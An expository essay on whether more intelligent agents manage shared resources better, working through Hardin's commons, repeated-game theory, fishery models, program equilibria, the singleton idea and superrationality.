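# Does greater intelligence lead to better long-term collective decisions? The case of shared resources

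## What a commons problem is, and what intelligence could do about it

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people out of and where each person's use leaves less for others. Fisheries, pastures, forests and groundwater are the usual examples. The atmosphere is another, since people can put only so much waste gas into it without harm. Many such resources renew themselves. A fishery provides a catch year after year if boats leave enough fish to breed, and the amount they can take each period without shrinking the stock is called the sustainable yield. People often take more than that, and some do so knowingly.

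Shared resources are therefore a good test of whether more intelligent agents (people, groups or machines) would make better long-term decisions together. The safeguard claim is that greater intelligence by itself protects agents from ruinous collective decisions. On this view, overfishing is a kind of mistake that cleverer fishers would stop making. The rival view is that restraint depends on incentives, rules, patience and social skill, and that clever fishers who lack these will deplete the fish stock faster.

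Economists sort goods by two properties: whether people can be kept from using the good, and whether one person's use leaves less for others (Dubois, Farolfi and colleagues, 2020, *Contrasting effects of information sharing on common-pool resource extraction behavior*). A sandwich has both properties. A public radio broadcast has neither, which makes it a public good. A fishery in open water has only the second. Both the broadcast and the fishery invite free-riding, which means benefiting from other people's contributions or restraint without doing one's share. For example, someone can listen to the broadcast without ever donating, or catch as many fish as possible while others leave some to breed.

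### Hardin's pasture

The most famous argument that sensible people will ruin what they share is in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, by the ecologist Hardin (1968), who took the scenario from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. A herdsman is deciding whether to add one more animal to a pasture open to all. He keeps all the proceeds when he sells the animal, so his gain is nearly +1. The extra grazing harms the pasture, but all the herdsmen share that harm, so his part of it is only a fraction of −1. He therefore adds the animal, and then another. Every other herdsman reasons the same way, and together they ruin the pasture.

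In *Social Dilemmas*, the psychologist Dawes (1980) made a small correction to this arithmetic. For the group to lose, the extra animal must do more total harm than good. If the two are equal, the animal only moves wealth from the other herdsmen to its owner. Dawes imagines a pasture that supports ten bulls of 1,000 pounds each. Adding an eleventh reduces the weight of every bull to 900 pounds. The herdsman who added it now has two bulls with a combined weight of 1,800 pounds instead of one weighing 1,000, a gain of 800, but the herd's total weight falls from 10,000 pounds to 9,900.

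Hardin's herdsman is "a rational being" who helps to ruin the pasture by reasoning correctly about his own interest. Hardin concluded that such problems have no technical solution, meaning one that changes only the techniques of the natural sciences and asks for little or no change in people's values. His main concern was population growth, and he wanted limits on the freedom to have children. He thought appeals to conscience would also fail, since people who heed them lose ground to those who don't. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes, parking meters and fines. This remedy still requires intelligence, because people must see that they need the coercion before they will agree to it, and Hardin relied on education to show them. The herdsman therefore uses reason both to decide to add an animal and to vote for restrictions. Much of the dispute over the safeguard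 claim is about whether people who are good at the first will also manage the second.

A well-known flaw in Hardin's argument is that it assumes open access, meaning that nobody owns or regulates the pasture and anyone may take from it. Most historical commons were not open access. *The Drama of the Commons*, by Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, recounts that researchers who knew such places objected that Hardin had confused open access with common property, under which a definite group owns the resource and has rules about who may use it and how much. Two of these critics, Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop, wrote in 1975 that "common property is not everyone's property." Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Retrospectives*, argue that Hardin also confused a resource with the way people govern it. A pasture is a resource, and a commons, in the proper sense, is one way of governing it. They argue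 that by assuming open access, Hardin ruled out the possibility that the herdsmen might talk to each other and make rules, which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many real communities doing.

Thirty years later, Hardin accepted part of this. In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) concluded from his critics' responses that his biggest mistake had been to leave out the word "unmanaged". But he still described a managed commons as either socialism or private enterprise, which leaves out the village that manages its own pasture. His core argument does hold for the special case where many users take from a resource independently and no rule restrains them. Choices that are sensible for each user can then lead to ruin for the whole group.

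### The dilemma in numbers

Hardin's pasture is an example of a social dilemma, which Dawes defines as a situation in which each person does better by the selfish choice whatever the others do, yet everyone does better if all cooperate than if all are selfish. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police hold two accomplices. If both keep silent, both get light sentences, and if both inform, both get long ones. If only one informs, he goes free or nearly so, and the other gets the heaviest sentence. Each shortens his own sentence by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and end up worse off than if they had kept silent.

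The outcome in which both inform is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The term doesn't imply that the result is good for anyone.

Dubois and his co-workers used a commons game with the same structure in their laboratory in Montpellier. Each of four players may take between 0 and 10 tokens from a pool of 40. A player who takes *y* tokens while the group takes *Y* in total earns 3*y* − 0.01875*Y*² units of experimental money, so every token pays its taker and costs all four. This formula gives the following earnings for one player in one round:

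| | The other three take 5 each | The other three take 10 each |
|---|---|---|
| This player takes 5 | 7.5 | −8.0 |
| This player takes 10 | 18.3 | 0 |

Taking 10 is better in both columns. If all four players therefore take 10, each earns nothing, although each could have earned 7.5. Analysing the table more carefully does not help them, because it still leads each player to take 10.

That holds for players who care only about the money. Dawes distinguishes payoffs from what people want, since many people would not rob a bank even if they were certain to get away with it. Someone who would feel ashamed to take 10 tokens is playing a different game from the one in the table, and restraint may be their best choice. A clever person's choice in a social dilemma therefore depends on what they care about as well as on the payoffs.

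### Five users of a lake

Unlike tokens, fish breed, so the catch in a real fishery also affects how many fish there are later. In a hypothetical lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish, whatever is left after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses the same growth rule in GovSim, its simulation of AI language models sharing a fishery. If the lake's five users each take 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 tons double back to 100, and the users can go on like this forever.

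Now suppose one user takes 15 tons, just once. The group has caught 55 tons, so 45 remain and the stock grows back to 90. To keep it there, the users can take only 45 tons a month, or 9 each. If they do, the extra 5 tons taken once reduce the group's catch by 5 tons in every later month, and the user who took them bears only 1 ton of that monthly loss.

Whether the extra catch is worth it to that user depends on the discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that someone gives to next month's payoff relative to this month's. A ton next month counts as δ tons now, a ton the month after as δ², and so on. Losing one ton in every later month therefore counts as losing δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ) tons now.

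- A sole owner of the lake gains 5 tons now and loses 5 tons a month afterwards. The extra catch pays only if 5 > 5δ/(1 − δ), that is, if δ is below 1/2.
- One user of five gains the same 5 tons and loses 1 ton a month. The extra catch pays if 5 > δ/(1 − δ), that is, if δ is below 5/6.

Users whose discount factor lies between 1/2 and 5/6 are in a social dilemma in exactly Dawes's sense. If all five take an extra 5 tons, they catch 75 in total, the stock recovers only to 50, and from then on each can take 5 tons a month instead of 10. None of them, as sole owner, would accept those smaller catches in return for the extra fish now. But each does better by taking the extra fish, however many others do the same, because it reduces their own later catch by only 1 ton a month.

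Only a very impatient person has a discount factor below 5/6 a month, since at that rate a ton of fish a year from now counts for about a ninth of a ton today. So five reasonably patient users might well leave this lake alone. Restraint is harder to sustain with more users, because the threshold for *n* users is *n*/(*n* + 1). With a hundred users it is about 0.99 a month, and anyone who would want a return of 13 per cent a year on an investment is below that.

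The threshold of 5/6 also assumes that the stock stays at 90. If the five users restore it by taking only 8 tons each in the second month, the one who overfished has gained 5 tons and lost 2, so overfishing benefits that user, however patient. (A sole owner who made the same repair would give up 10 tons next month for 5 now, so the owner's threshold is still 1/2.) Neighbours who help restore the stock and never retaliate therefore make overfishing more attractive. The theory of repeated games covers what happens when they do retaliate.

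### One able owner, or many able users

The two thresholds separate two situations that people easily confuse when they ask whether intelligence protects the future. In one, a single owner controls the whole lake and bears all the losses from overfishing. In the other, many users compete for the fish and each bears a fraction of the losses. A more intelligent sole owner should make fewer errors about how many fish there are and how fast they breed, and has every reason to use the better estimate. Making all five users more intelligent reduces the same errors but doesn't change how the losses are divided among them.

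Fisheries economists relied on this contrast in the 1950s and 1960s. In the model of Gordon and Schaefer, as Dietz and colleagues describe it, fishers under open access put in more effort than either the biology or the economics of the fishery justifies, because each considers his own costs and ignores those he imposes on others. A single owner would fish less and earn more. Many governments accordingly took over forests, pastures and inshore waters. The results were sometimes disastrous, because governments without the staff to watch a forest could not enforce their ownership, and users behaved as they would under open access.

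Even a real sole owner might not preserve the fish. In the invented lake, a ton of fish left in the water becomes two tons next month. An owner with a discount factor below 1/2 values those two tons at less than one ton today, and so would empty the lake even with a perfect understanding of it.

### What "more intelligent" may mean

Both the owner who empties the lake and the users who overfish it could be highly intelligent in some sense of the word. In arguments about the commons, people use "intelligence" to mean at least four different abilities or dispositions, and these do not all influence collective decisions in the same direction.

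One is understanding the resource, such as knowing that the lake can stand a catch of 50 tons but not 60. Better understanding should help when people overfish out of ignorance. In 1625 the jurist Hugo Grotius wrote that the ocean was large enough for all the fishing anyone could do, and anyone who believes this has no reason to hold back. But understanding can also remove a useful fear. A user who wrongly thinks that a single ton too many will kill the lake is careful not to overfish, while a better-informed neighbour knows that an extra 5 tons means a loss of only 1 ton a month.

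Making a user more patient, by raising their discount factor from 0.7 to 0.9, is enough to end the overfishing in the five-user lake without changing what the user knows. But it is doubtful that patience is part of intelligence, because it depends at least partly on what someone wants, and someone who calculates brilliantly may not care about next year.

Strategic calculation is another relevant ability. It means working out which choice serves one's own ends, given what others are likely to do. Hardin's herdsman has plenty of it. It lets a user see when an extra catch would be profitable, and it may also let a group design a quota that nobody would gain by breaking.

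The last is inferring what other people believe, want and intend, which psychologists call theory of mind. It matters most where users would willingly hold back if they were sure that others would too. The economist Runge argued that many villagers are in this position, since their families have lived together for generations and expect to continue. Their main difficulty is getting that assurance, and the temptation to cheat matters less. Dawes reached a similar view from the laboratory evidence of his day. He proposed that people cooperate when they have thought about the dilemma enough to understand it and have some reason to believe that others will not defect. Being good at reasoning about fish stocks helps with the first condition at most.

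Researchers do not measure all four abilities separately. Baggio, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *The importance of cognitive diversity for sustaining the commons*, treat theory of mind as distinct from general intelligence, which is what scores on different mental tests have in common. They expect people with high general intelligence to understand better how a resource behaves, but also to work out faster which strategy brings them the highest net benefit, and to be more likely to overharvest when they are unsure what others will do. If that is right, one test score reflects two abilities with opposite effects on the lake, so a higher score could help or harm it overall, depending on the situation.

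### How strong a claim

The safeguard claim has several versions, and its critics often attack a different one from the one its supporters defend. The strongest version is that intelligence guarantees good collective decisions, so sufficiently intelligent agents will not ruin a resource they depend on. A more modest version is that intelligence makes good decisions more likely, other things being equal. The weakest is that intelligence helps only under certain conditions, such as when users can talk to each other or somebody enforces the rules.

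The lake is a counterexample to the guarantee. Five users who know everything about it, calculate without error and have a discount factor of 0.7 will overfish it if nothing restrains them. Saying that users this short-sighted or selfish are not truly intelligent would make the guarantee true by definition, and would leave no reason to expect agents who are better at mathematics or planning to look after the lake.

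The same counterexample does not refute the claim about likelihood, just as one sober driver's crash does not show that sobriety is useless. Testing that claim requires comparing how often many groups ruin their resource when they differ in intelligence but are otherwise alike. Testing the conditional version requires such comparisons under different rules and circumstances, and its proponents have to name the conditions beforehand. Otherwise they could explain every failure of intelligent people by the absence of some condition that nobody had mentioned.

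## What game theory predicts for perfectly calculating users

Game theorists usually assume that players know the payoffs and never make mistakes. Nobody is like this, but the assumption is useful for testing the safeguard claim. These players calculate strategically as well as anyone could, so if they still ruin a shared resource, better strategic calculation would not have saved it.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, perfectly calculating players both defect, meaning they make the selfish choice. But users of a fishery usually meet again the next season and can respond to what the others did the season before.

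### Why repetition can make restraint pay

Suppose two players face the same prisoner's dilemma round after round. In each round, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Suppose also that both players cooperate until somebody defects, and after that they defect forever.

A player who keeps cooperating earns 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the discount factor. A player who defects earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

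δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what a player gains in the round of defection. The denominator is that gain plus the 2 points the player loses in each later round. The same calculation applies to the token game from Montpellier. A player who takes 10 tokens while the others take 5 earns 18.3 instead of 7.5, and if the others respond by taking 10 from then on, everyone earns nothing. Restraint is therefore worthwhile if δ is at least (18.3 − 7.5)/18.3, or about 0.59.

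Players may also give future rounds less weight because the game might end before they happen. The chance that the game continues for another round, called the continuation probability, works like a discount factor. Even players who care about next year as much as this year will defect if that chance is only 40 per cent.

Mistakes make cooperation harder in a similar way. Suppose that in each round, with probability *p*, one of two cooperating players wrongly believes the other has defected and starts to retaliate. The condition then becomes δ(1 − *p*) ≥ 0.5. If *p* is 0.25, the players need a discount factor of at least 0.67.

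### Too many equilibria

Cooperation is only one of the outcomes that repetition makes possible. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* states the general result, known as the folk theorem, for an endlessly repeated game between two players who care about their average payoff. Any pair of average payoffs that some pattern of play would produce is an equilibrium outcome, as long as each player gets at least as much as they could earn if the other did everything possible to limit their payoff. In the game above, that minimum is 1 point a round. Similar results hold for players who discount the future, if they are patient enough.

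This allows many different outcomes. For example, one player might cooperate in every round while the other alternates between cooperating and defecting. The player who always cooperates then averages 1.5 points and the other averages 4. This is unfair, but 1.5 is still better than the 1 point per round that each player gets if both always defect. If any departure from the pattern leads to permanent defection, both players will stick to it, provided their discount factor is above about 0.84. Both players defecting forever is also an equilibrium, however patient they are.

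Perfectly calculating players could reach any of these outcomes. Each player chooses the best response to what they expect the other to do, so if both expect defection, both defect and their expectations prove correct. Both would prefer mutual cooperation, but neither can bring it about alone. They need some way to change what they expect from each other, such as a conversation or an agreed rule. The folk theorem therefore supports only a weak version of the safeguard claim, in which patient and intelligent users are able to preserve a resource but may not do so.

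### When everyone knows the last round

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma breaks down if the players know which round is the last. Suppose there will be exactly 100 rounds. Nobody can retaliate after round 100, so both players defect in it. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect in round 99 as well. The same reasoning applies to round 98, and so on back to the start. Game theorists call this backward induction. Each player gets 100 points instead of the 300 they would get by cooperating in every round. Every equilibrium of this game has the same outcome, though Neyman points out that real people in experiments do sometimes cooperate.

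Better reasoning leaves the players worse off here. Two players who realised only that they should defect in the last round would cooperate 99 times, defect once and earn 298 points each. Holders of a fishing licence that expires on a known date can have the same reason to stop limiting their catch as the date approaches.

Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, proved that limiting the complexity of players' strategies can make cooperation possible, even if the players care only about their own payoffs. He assumed that each player must use a strategy that a simple machine with a fixed number of states could carry out. The machine's current state determines its next move. Copying the other player's last move takes only two states, but defecting for the first time in round 100 takes about a hundred, because the machine has to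 count the rounds.

Neyman later stated the result exactly. For any whole number *k*, if the number of rounds, *T*, is large enough and the number of states each player may use lies between *T*^(1/*k*) and *T*^*k*, then there is an equilibrium in which the players earn within 1/*k* of the payoff from cooperating throughout. Machines too small to count the rounds cannot tell when the game is about to end. Larger machines could count, but the players can begin with a complicated sequence of moves that takes up most of their states, leaving too few for counting.

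The limits can therefore be very generous, but cooperation still requires them. A machine with about 10^30 states can carry out any strategy in a game of 100 rounds, and players with machines that large again defect in every round. In the later paper *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Neyman showed that cooperation is possible even if only one of the two players has a suitable limit. The possible equilibrium payoffs then cover the whole range allowed by the folk theorem, so limited players can still end up defecting.

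Simpler players do not necessarily cooperate more. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite automata play the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, studied players who also want their machines to be as small as possible, as long as this doesn't lower their payoff. He found that cooperation could not be the outcome, even in a game that never ends. If both players always cooperate, neither uses the states that would punish the other, so both drop them to make their machines smaller. Each can then exploit the other. Simplicity helps in Neyman's game because it stops players from planning for the last round, and other kinds of simplicity may not help at all.

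### Two countries and one fish stock

The repeated prisoner's dilemma leaves out the growth of the stock. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980), written at a time of many international conflicts over fishing rights, introduced a model that includes it. The model is now one of the standard ones for a shared renewable resource.

Two users share a stock of size *x*, measured in units that make an unfished stock settle at 1. Each takes a catch, and the remaining stock *s* grows to *s*^α by the next period, where α is between 0 and 1. If α = 0.5, for example, a remaining stock of 0.25 grows to 0.5. A user's payoff in each period is the logarithm of their catch, so doubling a small catch adds as much to the payoff as doubling a large one. Both users know all this and can see the stock. Each bases their catch only on the current stock, not on who took what in the past, so neither punishes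 the other for overfishing.

The solution needs only a little algebra. Suppose that from the next period on, each user takes some fixed fraction of whatever stock there is. Leaving *s* in the water then adds α log *s* to the logarithm of the next catch, α² log *s* to the one after, and so on. With discounting, these terms add up to

(αδ + α²δ² + …) log *s* = [αδ/(1 − αδ)] log *s*.

Each user weighs this against the logarithm of their catch today, log *c*. One more unit of catch adds 1/*c* to today's payoff and takes αδ/(1 − αδ) × 1/*s* from the future. At the best catch the two are equal, which gives

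*s* = [αδ/(1 − αδ)] × *c*.

Someone managing the fishery for both users would follow the same rule, but with the total catch in place of *c*, and so would leave the fraction αδ of the stock. Two separate users each apply the rule to their own catch, which is only half the total, so they leave too little. Since *x* = 2*c* + *s*, the fraction they leave is αδ/(2 − αδ). *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) reaches the same equilibrium with a longer derivation.

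With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, joint management leaves a fraction 0.45 of the stock in each period, and separate users leave about 0.29. In each case the long-run stock equals the fraction left, because with α = 0.5 the stock *x* settles where it equals the square root of the product of *x* and that fraction. In the long run, separate users each catch about 0.103 a period, compared with 0.124 under joint management. Their catches are smaller because both overfish, even though neither makes an error.

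The same algebra for *n* users gives the fraction αδ/(*n* − (*n* − 1)αδ). With α = 0.5, the users leave these fractions of the stock after each harvest:

| Number of users | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or joint management | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

More patient users leave more of the resource in every row, but patience doesn't make up for having more users. Two users with a discount factor of 0.99 leave only as much as a sole owner with a discount factor of about 0.66.

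The same result holds without the logarithm. In *Strategic Exploitation of a Common-Property Resource under Uncertainty*, Antoniadou, Koulovatianos and Mirman (2007) studied all games of this type that have a single equilibrium in which every user takes the same fixed fraction of the stock. They proved that adding a user always raises the share that the group takes. They also stress that this happens under perfect foresight. The users can see that overfishing will leave them worse off later, but it is still their best choice given what the others are doing.

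The stock in this model never dies out, because small stocks recover very fast under its growth rule. Amir and Nannerup also consider a stock that grows by the same percentage at any size. If it grows by 15 per cent a period and δ is 0.9, the stock still increases by 3.5 per cent a period after harvests under joint management, but two separate users shrink it by about 6 per cent a period until practically nothing is left. (The paper prints the two growth formulas the wrong way round.) A stock that grew by 30 per cent would survive either way, so whether perfectly rational users destroy the stock or only use it wastefully depends on how the stock grows.

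### Seeing the stock, and remembering who took what

Amir and Nannerup found that better information can make the two users worse off. If each user has to fix a complete schedule of catches at the start and never gets to look at the stock again, they follow the same plan in equilibrium that a joint manager would choose.

The explanation lies in what happens to the extra fish that one user leaves in the water. If the other user watches the stock and takes about 35 per cent of it each period, much of the benefit of those extra fish goes to that user. If the other's future catches are already fixed, the user who left the fish gets the whole benefit. (The result requires that growth is not random, and that one user's catch doesn't lower the price the other gets.)

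More information still can bring the users back to the joint plan. In *The Great Fish War* they see the stock but ignore the past. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, let them remember every catch and threaten to return to the fish war if anyone breaks an agreement. With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the agreement gives each user 27.5 per cent of the stock. The best way to cheat is to take about 40 per cent once, after which both users take 35 per cent in each period. Neither user gains by cheating if

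δ log(2 − αδ) ≥ δ(1 − α) log 2 + (1 − δ) log(1 + αδ).

(This corrects a misprint in Amir and Nannerup's last term.) With α = 0.5, the condition holds for any discount factor above about 0.55, so two fairly patient users could keep to the joint plan without anyone enforcing it.

However, they would have to believe the threat. After a breach, both users would do better to return to the agreement than to carry on a fish war, and someone planning to cheat may count on this. Cave examined which agreements survive when users can renegotiate. He concluded that threats can make both users better off, but that repeated or severe breaches limit how much cooperation is possible.

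### Separate users who spare the resource

Users don't always overuse a resource, even if they ignore past catches. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, studied a general class of games like the fish war and constructed an example in which separate users take less than a joint manager would. This can happen even though each user ignores the harm to the other, because a strategy that depends only on the stock can contain a threat. If both users plan to grab everything they can once the stock falls below a certain level, neither wants to push it below that level. If the level is high enough, they will leave more fish than is good for them.

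Underusing the resource also leaves users worse off than they could be, and Dutta and Sundaram proved that users' payoffs fall short in this way in all of these equilibria. Self-interested users therefore don't necessarily deplete the resource, but they still manage it badly.

Akao and Sorger (2012), in *On the sustainability of a common property resource*, describe a model by Dockner and Nishimura in which a group acting together would use up the resource, because that serves its members best. In the same model, users acting separately can end up preserving some of it. Someone who cares more about the resource than about its users might therefore prefer that they act separately. Cooperation and conservation are different goals, and intelligent agents might achieve one without the other.

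There are often many equilibria here too. *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* (Sorger, 1998) shows that a sufficiently productive resource has infinitely many. All of them involve overuse, but some keep the stock as close as one likes to the efficient level for as long as one likes. Yet if there are enough users, it is also an equilibrium for everyone to harvest as fast as they can. *All symmetric equilibria in differential games with public goods* (Jaakkola and Wagener, 2020) also reports many equilibria in a model of climate change. Only one of them has countries adjusting their efforts without sudden jumps as the problem grows. That equilibrium is worse for every country than any of the others, even though smooth behaviour may seem the natural thing to assume.

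Akao and Sorger showed that almost any path of resource use, sustainable or ruinous, is an equilibrium of some game that meets economists' usual assumptions. They choose the game to fit the path, and a particular lake with particular users has far fewer possible futures. Still, their result means that nobody can infer ruin just from knowing that users are rational and share a resource.

The prediction depends partly on how patient the users are. *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* reviews two decades of models in which credible threats of later punishment support cooperation in a commons under certain conditions. These threats work only if users care enough about the future. Sometimes patience is enough without threats. The five users of the lake leave it alone if their discount factor is above 5/6, and Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Draining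 the Energy Commons* that selfish users with a discount factor of 0.95 would preserve the shared energy reserve in their simulation.

### When anyone may join

All these models fix the number of users in advance. Under open access, newcomers arrive as long as they can make a profit. In Gordon's 1954 fishery model, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues summarise it, this competition uses up the whole surplus the fishery could have produced.

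In a hypothetical fishery, running a boat for a year costs the value of 2 tons of fish. A boat catches 10 tons a year when the stock is at its unfished level, and proportionally less when the stock is smaller. Each added boat lowers the long-run stock by 1 per cent of the unfished level.

A sole owner who wants the largest steady profit would run 40 boats. The stock would then stand at 60 per cent, each boat would catch 6 tons, and the profit would be worth 160 tons a year. But under open access, the profit of 4 tons per boat attracts more boats until there are 80 and the stock is down to 20 per cent. Each boat then catches 2 tons, which just covers its costs, and the total catch is a third smaller than the sole owner's.

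Each boat owner correctly expected to profit from entering the fishery, and anyone who had stayed away to protect the stock would have left room for someone else. Retaliation can't do much to sustain an agreement to fish less, because the profits from restraint would attract boats that were never part of it.

Fishing stops short of extinction here because it costs something. According to Akao and Sorger, the economist Partha Dasgupta made this point against Hardin in 1982. He wrote that few passages as famous as the one about the herdsmen contain as many errors, and that if each extra animal costs its owner more than the last, the herds will stop growing before they ruin the pasture. Hartwick's *Intertemporal Common Property Equilibria* (1980) analyses a fishery where fish become more expensive to catch as the stock shrinks. It finds several equilibria both for competing boats and for cooperating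 ones, so even in theory, competition doesn't necessarily bring too many boats or leave too few fish.

### Which inputs greater intelligence might change

In these models, what happens to the resource depends on the payoffs, the number of users, and the users' patience, information and errors. Intelligence should help most by reducing errors. The perfect players of game theory make none, but real users misjudge stocks and misread each other. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players who misread each other in one round out of four need a discount factor of 0.67 to cooperate. If they stop misreading each other, they need only 0.5, so pairs with discount factors between 0.5 and 0.67 become able to cooperate.

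More intelligent users might also be more patient, but that is an empirical question. Greater patience would make threats more effective and would reduce overfishing even without them. However, patient users in a fish war would still not have the same reason to conserve as a sole owner.

The effect of better information is harder to predict. Users need to know who took what to punish overfishing, but the fish war is worse than a pair of fixed schedules because users can see the stock. The effect of better forecasts is also uncertain. Antoniadou and colleagues found that random variation in how fast the fish breed does not affect users' choices in Levhari and Mirman's model. In a wider family of models, more variation worsens overfishing in some cases and reduces it in others.

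Reasoning well about a game doesn't change its payoffs or the number of players. To change those, someone has to impose a fine, set a quota or keep newcomers out. Intelligent people may be better at designing such measures, but the users must still manage to adopt them.

Intelligence can also change payoffs for the worse, because people use it to find cheaper ways of fishing. Dasgupta and his co-authors find that a fall in harvesting costs can ruin an unmanaged commons, as can a growing population or a sudden drop in the resource's productivity. If someone in the invented fishery designed a boat that cost half as much to run, the fleet would grow from 80 boats to 90, and the stock would fall from 20 per cent of its unfished level to 10.

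## Whether more capable agents could bind themselves to restraint

In the fish war, users choose only how much to catch. Real users can also change the rules, for example by signing a contract or putting somebody in charge. The best theoretical argument for the safeguard claim is that more capable agents would be better at this. They would foresee the ruin, design an agreement to prevent it, and make the agreement binding.

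### Contracts

If the five users of the lake have a discount factor of 0.7, a user who catches an extra 5 tons once gains about 2.7 tons, after subtracting the discounted losses from smaller catches later. But if all five do it, each ends up about 6.7 tons worse off. If they sign a contract requiring anyone who overfishes to give the others 3 tons, users no longer gain by overfishing, even if they are no more patient or generous than before.

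Signing is also safe if the contract binds each user only when the others sign too. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes legal contracts as commitments that each party makes conditional on the other's.

Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that if bargaining cost nothing, people would always agree on the arrangement that produces the most value, whoever had the law on their side. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy 3 tons of crops a year, three destroy 6, and a ton sells for $1, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the rancher is liable, keeping that steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he isn't liable, the farmer will pay him up to $3 to get rid of it, so keeping it means giving up that payment. Either way, he keeps the third steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him, so the law affects how much money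 each of them ends up with but not the size of the herd.

The same reasoning applies to Hardin's pasture. In Dawes's version, the herdsman who adds an eleventh bull gains 800 pounds of beef, while the other herdsmen together lose 900. They could pay him the value of 850 pounds of beef to keep the bull off the pasture, and everyone would be better off than if he added it.

However, Coase pointed out that people can't trade rights until those rights are legally assigned, and under open access nobody has any to sell.

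### Programs that read each other

A contract usually needs a court to enforce it. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how players could make conditional commitments through software instead. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 article by Howard. Each player submits a computer program that will choose for them, and each program can read the text of the other. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both players could submit this program:

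> If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player earns 3 points under the payoffs from the repeated game. A player who submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 1 point. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, called a program equilibrium. Cooperation normally needs repetition to make threats possible, but here one round is enough because the threat is part of the program.

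Tennenholtz extended this to any number of players. In the Montpellier game, for example, four players could each submit the same program, which takes 5 tokens if all four texts match and 10 if they don't. Each player then earns 7.5. If one player submits a different program, the other three take 10 tokens each, and that player can't earn more than zero.

The players must be able to read each other's programs and be sure that the program they read is the one that will run. People cannot show each other their minds in this way, but software agents might, and so might institutions that publish their rules and follow them. This possibility is the best reason to think that some very capable agents could escape social dilemmas that trap people. However, their escape would depend on being readable, and a highly intelligent agent may be harder to read than a simple one.

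Programs that look for exact copies of themselves are also fragile. If one player's program has an extra space, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" for this reason, and study programs that run the other program to see what it does. Two such programs could simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that avoids this. With a small probability, say 1 per cent, it cooperates without simulating the other program, and otherwise it copies what the other program would do against it, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. Two of Oesterheld's programs always cooperate with each other, even if different people wrote them, while a program that always defects earns only 1.04 points on average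 against one of them.

Using programs doesn't determine which agreement the players reach. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support the same wide range of outcomes as the folk theorem, including very unequal ones. If one player submits a program for a 60–40 split and the other submits one for a 40–60 split, the programs' texts differ, so each program punishes the other player.

### A single decision-maker

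Contracts and programs leave the users separate, but another solution is to put one decision-maker above them all. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control such things as taxes and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Even a moral code might become one, if its followers favoured each other so strongly that everyone else found it worthwhile to join. Many people with different goals could live within a singleton, as they do in a democracy.

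Bostrom says any singleton could solve global coordination problems. It would then be like the lake's sole owner, who can still choose to empty the lake. Bostrom accepts that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. If a country adopts a ruinous policy, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it, and it can copy what works elsewhere. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to make these remedies possible, and it might last forever.

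He nevertheless thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, states and international organisations. That is weak evidence, since today's international organisations are far from having the powers he describes. He also suggested that one group might gain a decisive lead in artificial intelligence or nanotechnology and stop others from catching up. That would require one group to be much more capable than the rest, so it gives no reason to expect a singleton when everyone becomes more intelligent together.

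### Choosing as if everyone will choose alike

Some philosophers and economists have claimed that ideal reasoners would cooperate without any contract, court or world government. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made this claim in 1983 and called such reasoning superrationality. He argued that two perfect reasoners facing the same problem must reach the same conclusion, so they will either both cooperate or both defect. Since both prefer mutual cooperation, both should cooperate.

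This assumes that the players reason alike and know it. Hofstadter put the dilemma to twenty friends, each of whom made a single choice to play against all the others, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in dollars. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so clever people evidently don't all reason alike. The defectors earned $43 each, while the cooperators, who had hoped the others would reason as they did, earned $15 each. All twenty would have earned $57 each if everyone had cooperated.

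Game theorists object to the argument even for identical players. They say that my choice may match my twin's but doesn't cause it, so I earn more by defecting whatever my twin does. The dispute is over whether a player should consider only what a choice causes or also what it implies about others who reason the same way. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) points out that this dispute has more practical importance for computer programs than for people, because two AI agents can share the same source code.

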